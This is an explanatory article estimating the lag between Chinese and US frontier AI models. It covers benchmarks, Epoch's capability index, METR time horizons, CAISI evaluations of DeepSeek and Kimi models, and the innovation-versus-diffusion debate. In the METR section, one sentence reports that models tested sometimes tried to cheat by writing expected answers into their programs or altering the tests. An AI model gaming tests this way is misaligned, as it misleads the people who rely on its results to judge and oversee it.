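# How far Chinese AI models lag the US frontier, and whether spreading a technology matters more than inventing it first

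## The models being compared, and the difference between inventing and adopting

The most capable AI systems come from companies in the United States and China. American companies have led since the current kind of system appeared. Several institutes, government bodies and commentators have estimated the gap by asking how long ago American companies had a system as capable as the best Chinese one today. In 2026 their estimates ranged from a few weeks to nine months.

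Evidence about the size of the lag may not settle how much it matters to national power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power by spreading a major technology through their economies, more than by inventing it first. Others think that even a brief lead in AI could be decisive.

### Models, compute and benchmarks

Large language models are programs that take in text, and now usually images too, and produce text, computer code or instructions for other software. A model's abilities depend on its parameters, the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, it practises tasks, and the developer's software rewards good attempts, adjusting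 the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. A developer can release a new version by doing more post-training on an existing model instead of training one from scratch. According to Moonshot's Kimi site, the company made its October 2026 flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by taking K3 and using far more computing power on post-training.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Developers buy or rent specialised chips to supply it, many thousands at a time. More compute generally yields a more capable model, which is why American limits on selling advanced chips to China get so much attention. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that launched its M4 model in December 2026, complained of "persistent compute constraints" and said it had redesigned the model to run on several makes of chip. Answering each user's query also takes compute, so a company short of chips has to choose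 between serving users and training its next model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. In Terminal-Bench, for example, a model does jobs at a computer's command line, and its score is the share of jobs that pass automatic tests. On version 4.0, Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both American models. Those scores put K3.1 Pro close to the better of the two American models at command-line work, but a model can be strong there and weaker elsewhere. Some testers therefore combine several benchmarks into a single index. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses nine, ranging from programming to research-level physics, and the best American model scores well above K3.1 Pro on its index.

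A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in the spring of 2023, but it no longer is.

### Open and closed models

An open-weight model has parameters, also called weights, that anyone may download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through an app or a paid connection. Its developer can raise the price, refuse a request or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over copies that people have already downloaded.

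Most of the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. Anyone may run Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, but in practice they need a rack of expensive chips or must rent from a company that has one. Its parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is too much for any home computer, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Licence terms also vary. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its V4.1 Flash model in September 2026 under the MIT License, which permits commercial use with almost no conditions, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro, as the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, shows.

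Chinese developers often sell access to a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July 2026 and released the weights ten days later. It released K3.1 Pro's weights about two weeks after launch, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release in early November. MiniMax's M4 was still closed in the first days of December, though the company planned to release the weights within weeks, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). The best Chinese model is therefore usually also the best open-weight model, but it may not be during the few weeks before its weights are released.

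### The companies

In the US, Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google makes Gemini. Other US companies, including xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also build large models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the commentator Gul (2026) judges the frontier to be largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Four Chinese developers recur in the comparisons. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, began at Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. MiniMax has recently joined these four. ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan also have their own models.

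Gul thinks having this many companies is itself a Chinese strength, since the country could still compete if one or two of them failed. That may be right, but a large number of competitors is no evidence that any of them is close to the frontier. The number does affect how to read a lag, because the company with the best Chinese model changes every few months. An estimate compares each country's best model at a given date, regardless of which company made it, so a company may fall behind without its country doing so.

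### The main releases, in order

| Date | Model | Developer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed |
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | Open-weight |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed |
| April 2026 | V4 (preview) | DeepSeek | Open-weight |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed |
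| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed |
| December 2026 | M4 | MiniMax | Closed at launch, weights promised |

Every other developer in the US and China spent a year or more trying to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 was the first Chinese model to attract wide attention outside the field. Few people had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025. Gul recalls that its sudden fame then wiped a trillion dollars off the value of American technology shares.

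The name DeepSeek V4 covers models of different strength, so a test of "V4" from May and one from September evaluate different models. DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and the official V4 Pro on 13 August, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). It also released an official version of V4 Flash on 31 July, and DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists benchmark results for that version far above those of the Pro preview.

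Kimi K3 followed in July. Moonshot said the model's performance approached that of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, and people began arguing almost immediately about how close it really was.

Which models are strongest in December 2026 depends somewhat on the ranking used. Fable 5.2 comes first with 65 points on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. On the website Arena, where people choose between anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first and Fable 5.2 seventh in the third week of November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Arena votes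 record which answers people like, which is not quite the same as what a model can do. The leading American models are Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

Two Chinese models, MiniMax's M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, share the top place among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. Both scored 47, which is 28 points above MiniMax's previous model, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). M4 beat K3.1 Pro on a test of programming in large existing codebases, as well as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.4, both released in November, but K3.1 Pro did better at the command line.

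The index gives no way to convert the 18-point gap between 47 and 65 into months, and the gap doesn't reflect price. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $26.54 per test task with Fable 5.2. With M4, by the figures in its *MiniMax-M4*, it spent $1.74, about a fifteenth as much. A hospital or insurer choosing a model may well care more about the difference in price than the difference in score.

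### Innovation and diffusion

Innovation here means making a new technology work for the first time or pushing it beyond what anyone has managed. Diffusion is the later spread and productive use of that technology among firms, public bodies and people.

Widespread adoption can come decades after invention, as it did with electric motors in factories. Power companies began selling electricity in the 1880s, and factory owners could soon buy motors. At the time, a typical factory ran on one big steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to the machines by belts. Many owners who switched to electricity simply replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them rather little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor, so that machines could be arranged to suit the work and stopped individually. But this required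 new buildings, trained electricians and managers who understood the benefits, and electricity did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920.

Electricity is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that people can use and improve across most of an economy. A better loom mainly helps weavers, but the electric motor was used in looms, lathes, pumps, lifts and eventually refrigerators, and people in each trade found their own ways to improve it.

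Most people on either side of the argument treat AI as a technology of this kind, since the same model can draft a contract and find a fault in a program. Spreading it takes a lot of unglamorous work. In November 2026 Google's cloud business released a product for hospitals that links patient records, billing systems and clinical guidelines so that Gemini can help staff with paperwork. Much of the work is in linking these systems, and a more capable Gemini would not remove the need for it. A country can also make a lot of progress with technology invented elsewhere. On 22 November a United Nations scientific panel said that building frontier models is only one route to AI capability, and that governments can also use existing AI systems or adapt open-weight models, the Chinese state news agency reported in 新华网's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026).

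Gul says American companies aim at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work, while China cares more about practical uses and about spreading them. This contrast is partly right but too simple. China's main planning agency said in November that it would extend its "AI+" programme for promoting AI across industry, with mining, work at height and disaster relief among the first targets. But Beijing has also made leadership in AI a national priority, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), and American companies also care about selling what they make.

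### Why governments watch the lag

Officials in Washington want to keep the lead because they expect whoever controls the most advanced systems to dominate militarily, economically and technologically for years, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips partly to hold Chinese developers back, so the size of the lag is also an obvious, if crude, measure of whether the restrictions work.

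In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away rather than years, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. If such an ability appears first in a closed American model, the lag is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with the same ability for free.

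Beijing wants the lag to be short partly to gain influence abroad, a theme its state media dwell on. When Moonshot released K3's weights, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) presented Chinese open-weight models as a way to bring advanced, affordable AI to less developed countries, and accused Western companies of reserving the benefits for a few. That argument is easier to make with a model nearly as good as the American ones.

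## How a gap in test scores becomes a lag in months

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch inferred this lag from test results. To do so, it needed a scale that ranks old and new models together and a record of when American models reached each point on that scale.

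The scale is the harder part, because benchmarks tend to stop separating the best models within one to three years, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* points out. Testers then move on to harder ones, so GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have few tests in common. A score of 60% on one benchmark may also be a better result than 90% on another.

### Item response theory

Schools face the same problem when pupils sit different exams. If one pupil gets 80% on an easy paper and another gets 55% on a hard one, the percentages alone don't show who is better. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, handles this by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. It works as long as the exams overlap, for example because some pupils took both.

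The method assigns each test-taker an ability, and each question a difficulty and a slope. One formula connects them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so "difficulty" means the ability at which a test-taker succeeds half the time. As ability rises above that point, the chance climbs towards 100% without ever reaching it, and as ability falls below it, the chance sinks towards zero. Plotting the chance of success against ability gives an S-shaped curve, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* calls the item characteristic curve.

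The slope sets how sharply the curve rises in the middle. On a hypothetical question with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a test-taker with an ability of 145 has a 27% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 155 has a 73% chance. With a slope of 0.6, their chances would be 5% and 95%. The steeper question is much better for telling those two apart, but nearly useless for comparing test-takers with abilities of 170 and 180, since both will almost certainly get it right.

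The statistician starts with only a table of who answered which questions correctly, and a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce it. A big enough table contains far more results than unknowns, so only a narrow range of values will fit them all. This holds even though the estimates of ability and difficulty depend on each other, since a question counts as hard when able people miss it and people count as able when they answer hard questions.

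The test results don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose two reference points, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI replaces pupils with AI models and questions with whole benchmarks, so the formula predicts the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as the model's fitted ability. Epoch combines the formula with Bayesian statistics, so each score comes with a range of uncertainty.

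The two reference points are Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), at 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, lists both, and its appendix describes the benchmarks behind the index as covering coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. The scores have no meaning on their own, but the scale is meant to be linear, so Epoch AI's *FAQ* advises readers to treat a rise from 100 to 110 as about as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

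The results of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, show how Epoch AI places benchmarks on the scale. At one setting, the model's ECI was about 142. It scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Judging by that model alone, the competition's difficulty is below 142 and FrontierMath's is above it, but Epoch fits the curves to every model's results at once. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so models will probably approach the maximum score quickly, as Epoch expects.

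Epoch AI's index can score two models on the same scale even if they took none of the same tests, provided other models link the tests together. A good result on a difficult benchmark also counts for more, and nobody at Epoch has to choose the weights by hand, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind. They gave the statistical model no information about release dates, yet the estimated capabilities still rose in a roughly straight line over time, which is encouraging for converting points into months.

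The ECI averages different abilities into a single number, so it can hide large differences between them. A Chinese model might match an American one at programming and trail it badly at mathematics. The ECI is therefore a reasonable measure of the overall lag, but a poor way to estimate the lag in a particular skill.

### Looking back and looking forward

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has today. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. People who give a single figure usually mean the backward-looking lag, and "lag" here means the same unless otherwise stated.

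If both countries improve at steady rates, the backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's rate. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that rate, a 7-point gap is a backward-looking lag of six months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, its forward-looking lag is more than eight months.

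Companies release models weeks or months apart, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a given Chinese one. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released on 19 May 2026, scored 153.55 in Epoch's September 2026 data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored slightly lower, at 153.06, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, scored higher, at 155.07. The lag is 6.0 months counting from Google's model and 5.2 months counting from OpenAI's.

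Fitting a trend line avoids the choice. Epoch's line through the American frontier models passes 153.55 in early November 2025, which puts Qwen3.7-Max about 6.4 months behind. scaling01 fits a separate line to each country's models, which also shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. scaling01 admits that the answer depends on the kind of curve chosen and that a smooth line hides sudden changes. If a Chinese model jumped above its country's past trend, the fitted line would at first reflect little of the jump. scaling01's estimates for Kimi K3 from the two methods differ by roughly a month.

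Forward-looking lags are forecasts, so they are less certain than backward-looking ones. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and projected that it would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. The 90% range was about 9 to 14 months. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai each gave a lag of a little under nine months. Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 used an estimate of 161, converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. These forecasts assume that the companies keep improving at their recent pace.

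Measuring the lag behind older American models requires no forecast, because Chinese developers have since passed them. The table shows how long a Chinese model took to outscore each model that set a new ECI record from December 2024 to February 2026, using Epoch's September 2026 scores.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Released | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
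| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
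| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 5.3 |

The average wait for a Chinese model to pass a US record-holder is 6.7 months. Some of the winning margins are very narrow. For example, Qwen3-235B Thinking beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.14 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. OpenAI released the next record-holder, GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March 2026, and no Chinese model in Epoch's data had passed it by 1 September.

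### Epoch's rule for the United States and China

Epoch calculates its seven-month average lag by matching individual models. For each day, it takes the highest score any Chinese model had reached by then. It then finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better than that, treating scores within 1 point as equal. The time since that day is the lag. Epoch leaves out the earliest leading model from each country because neither was likely to be at the true frontier.

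The resulting lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024. An average that includes lags from that long ago isn't an estimate of today's lag, though people often quote it as one.

On 1 December 2025, near the end of Epoch's original data, the best Chinese score was 145.28, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.76, which is 1.48 points higher and so outside the 1-point allowance. Qwen3-Max had passed the best American score before o3, which was 144.03, from a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lag is therefore counted from o3's release on 16 April 2025, which makes it about 7.5 months.

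If Epoch had allowed a difference of 2 points, o3 would have counted as equal to Qwen3-Max. The next American model to lead by more than that was o3-pro, with 148.75 on 10 June, so the lag would have been 5.7 months. With an allowance of 4 points, the lag would have been measured from GPT-5 in August and come to 3.8 months. Only the allowance differs among the three cases. There is no natural value for it because the scores are so uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max ran from about 140 to 153.

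Epoch also revises the scores as new results come in. By September 2026 it had raised its score for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 144.60 to 146.47, which made that model the highest-scoring Chinese model on its release date, 1 December 2025. Epoch's new scores for o3 and o3-pro were 147.06 and 147.51. With the new scores and the original 1-point allowance, o3 counts as equal to DeepSeek-V3.2 but o3-pro, at 1.04 points higher, counts as ahead. The lag on 1 December 2025 therefore becomes 5.7 months instead of 7.5. If o3-pro had scored 0.05 points lower, it would also have counted as equal, and the lag would have been 3.8 months.

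Read literally, Epoch's rule conflicts with the published minimum lag of four months. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.33 in January 2025, only about a month after OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.28, so the lag on R1's release day should be about a month. Epoch may instead have counted from the September 2024 release of o1-mini, the last American model that R1 had matched, which gives 4.3 months.

The choice of counting rule changes the 2026 lag by about a month. With Epoch's September scores and the literal rule, the lag averaged 6.0 months from 1 January to 1 September 2026 and ranged from 4.4 to 7.7. Counting from the release of the last matched American model, it averaged 7.3 months and ranged from 5.3 to 9.6. Under either rule, there is little sign that the lag changed much from its earlier average. These scores predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, MiniMax's M4 and the American releases of November.

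Much of the variation within the year comes from the date on which the lag is measured. The lag grows by a day each day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops. By the literal rule, it was 7.7 months on 30 March 2026 and fell to 4.4 months the next day, when Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. It rose by about 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since. A 7-point gap equaled 14 months of progress at the old pace but equals only six at the new one. Part of the fall from the 14-month lag of 2024 may therefore reflect a faster American frontier, with Chinese models about as many points behind as before. Similarly, a 1-point allowance used to equal two months of progress and now equals less than one.

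### Why open-weight models look closer

Epoch AI has also used the ECI to compare open-weight models with the best models of any kind, and these lags are shorter. In October 2025 it put the average lag since the start of 2023 at about three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since January. Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, readers could easily mistake the figures of three, four and seven months for competing measurements of the same lag.

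The two averages differ partly because they count different models. The October comparison included American open-weight models. Epoch rated one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which closed the gap with the frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Chinese models were well behind at the time, so those weeks lower the average for open-weight models but not for Chinese models.

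The bigger difference is in what counts as catching up. In the open-weight comparisons, Epoch considered an open model to have caught up if the difference between the two scores wasn't statistically significant. In the October analysis, DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, therefore counted as a match for GPT-4, with 126. When the scores are uncertain enough, a model that is several points behind can also count as a match.

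Epoch described the test in more detail in its May 2026 analysis. It drew a random sample from its benchmark results, allowing the same result to appear more than once, recalculated every model's score from the sample, and repeated this many times. An open model counted as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, so it could be behind in 19 out of 20 and still pass. Models with few published results have more uncertain scores, so they may pass more easily than well-tested models of the same ability.

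When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher than the earlier model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. American open-weight models don't account for any of that difference, because the leading open-weight models in those five months were all Chinese. The literal US–China rule also gives an average lag of six months for 2026. That comparison includes closed Chinese models such as Qwen3.7-Max, but the two results are close enough to suggest that most of the apparent disagreement comes from the matching rule.

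Measuring the gap in points requires no such rule, since Epoch can subtract one score from the other on each day. The gap averaged 7 points in the October analysis and 8 in the May one, about the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. So for most purposes, six or seven months seems a better estimate of the lag from Epoch's 2026 data than four.

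Epoch itself thinks the four-month figure may be too low, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, and the leading American companies don't always release their most capable models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, uses its own version of the method, which includes some tests that developers have never seen.

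### What the months mean in length of task

A six-month lag doesn't show how much less the follower's models can do. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures what a model can do by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of one-hour software tasks, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones.

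In June 2025 METR tested four DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and added a set of short tasks to estimate their horizons. It gave no credit for runs in which a model tried to cheat, usually by writing the expected answers into its program or altering the tests. The strongest of the six, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, had a horizon of 31 minutes. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 29 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 39. METR concluded that mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about level with the frontier of late 2024.

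Counting from those two American models gives R1 a lag of between 5.7 and 7.2 months, close to the ECI estimate. The two methods are quite different, so their agreement gives the estimate some support, but the uncertainty is large. METR's 95% range for R1 ran from 13 to 64 minutes. METR also spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance out of each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones, so the Chinese models may have been somewhat better than their results indicate.

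METR's data also give the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time, and R1 did worse on this measure. Its 80% horizon was under four minutes, between those of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024. That would be a lag of 8.5 to 11 months. The uncertainty in R1's horizon is again very wide, from about one minute to eleven, and one model is too little evidence for a firm conclusion. But someone who needs a reliable model may face a longer lag than the headline figure suggests.

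The American frontier was moving quickly while this went on. OpenAI's o3, released six weeks before that version of R1, had a horizon of 92 minutes, three times as long. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. With a constant doubling time, a lag converts into a ratio between two horizons:

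leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A lag of four months is 1.1 doublings, so the leader's horizon is 2.2 times as long as the follower's. Eight months is 2.2 doublings, or a factor of 4.7. METR's longest horizon for a public model in that November report was 27 hours. A model four months behind would have a horizon of about 12.5 hours, and one eight months behind just under six. Each would succeed half the time, the first on tasks that take a skilled person roughly a day and a half of work and the second on tasks that take an afternoon.

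The ECI gives a similar result. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the 8-point gap of early 2026 is 1.6 doublings, or a threefold difference in time horizon. At METR's doubling time, a six-month lag would be a 3.2-fold difference.

These ratios depend heavily on the speed of progress. If horizons doubled every seven months, an eight-month lag would mean a factor of only 2.2. So if progress speeds up while the lag stays at six or seven months, Chinese models fall further behind in the length of task they can handle.

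## What government testers found

In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. That is a month or two longer than the lag in Epoch's data. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

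Government testers started with DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

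In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released that month. CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model so far, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, slightly better than GPT-5's 91.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the two were half a point apart. But on Cybench, a set of security exercises, K2 Thinking scored 40.0%, while GPT-5, by then three months old, scored 73.5%. The next Chinese models that CAISI tested were also close to the American ones on exam questions and well behind on longer tasks using software tools.

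### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. The eight-month figure is for the preview, not the official version released in August. CAISI compared V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks in five domains. The strongest of the three was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April. The others were Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

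| Domain | Benchmark | Held-out? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | No | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | Yes | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | No | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
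| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | No | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | No | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | No | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

The three mathematics sets are competition problems for strong high-school students, and the two science sets contain expert-level questions with short or multiple-choice answers. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model must fix bugs that users have reported in open-source programs. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the model must rewrite a working command-line program in another language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Its tasks are "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult security challenges, and CAISI estimated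 V4 Pro's score from a subset of them.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. It checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. In the tests where a model works as an agent, every model used the same supporting software and had the same budget of tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. The budget was a million tokens for PortBench and the security challenges and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens the model read counted for much less than those it wrote, which counted in full.

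CAISI combined the results using a version of item response theory that gives every task the same slope, which makes it simpler than Epoch's. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine, therefore counted for as much as all the mathematics benchmarks combined. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally would have made V4 Pro look better, because it was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but within 3 points of it on each mathematics benchmark.

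### What 460 points mean

The combined scores were 1260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Opus 4.6, 800 for V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9. For two models attempting the same task:

ratio of their odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

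GPT-5.5 was 460 points above V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. If V4 Pro already solves a task nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 gets to 99%, and few users would notice the difference.

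None of the benchmarks in the table shows a fourteenfold difference in odds, because each mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solved the three tasks in a benchmark 95%, 50% and 1% of the time, for an average of 49%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve them about 99.6%, 93% and 12% of the time, for an average of 68%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the middle task and the hard one. A benchmark made up mostly of easy tasks would show almost no difference between the two models, even with the same gap in ability.

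To convert points into months, CAISI identified the American model most similar to V4 Pro. It was GPT-5, released in August 2025, about eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI also fitted a trend line to each country's record-setting models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. If GPT-5's score was near 800, the frontier had gained about 55 points a month since its release. V4 Pro's margin of error was 28 points either way, or about half a month at that pace.

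### How DeepSeek's tests made the lag look like two months

The choice of tests affected the results much more than the margin of error did. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 used benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected, and CAISI read those results as putting V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old at the time. CAISI's own scores put V4 Pro 199 points below Opus 4.6, which means Opus 4.6 would solve about 76% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

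CAISI's table supports both results. On the five mathematics and science benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 90.6% and Opus 4.6 averages 88.8%. Based on those alone, V4 Pro looks equal to or slightly better than Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. On the other four benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 49% and Opus 4.6 averages 62%. V4 Pro did worst against the American frontier on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which DeepSeek included in its report.

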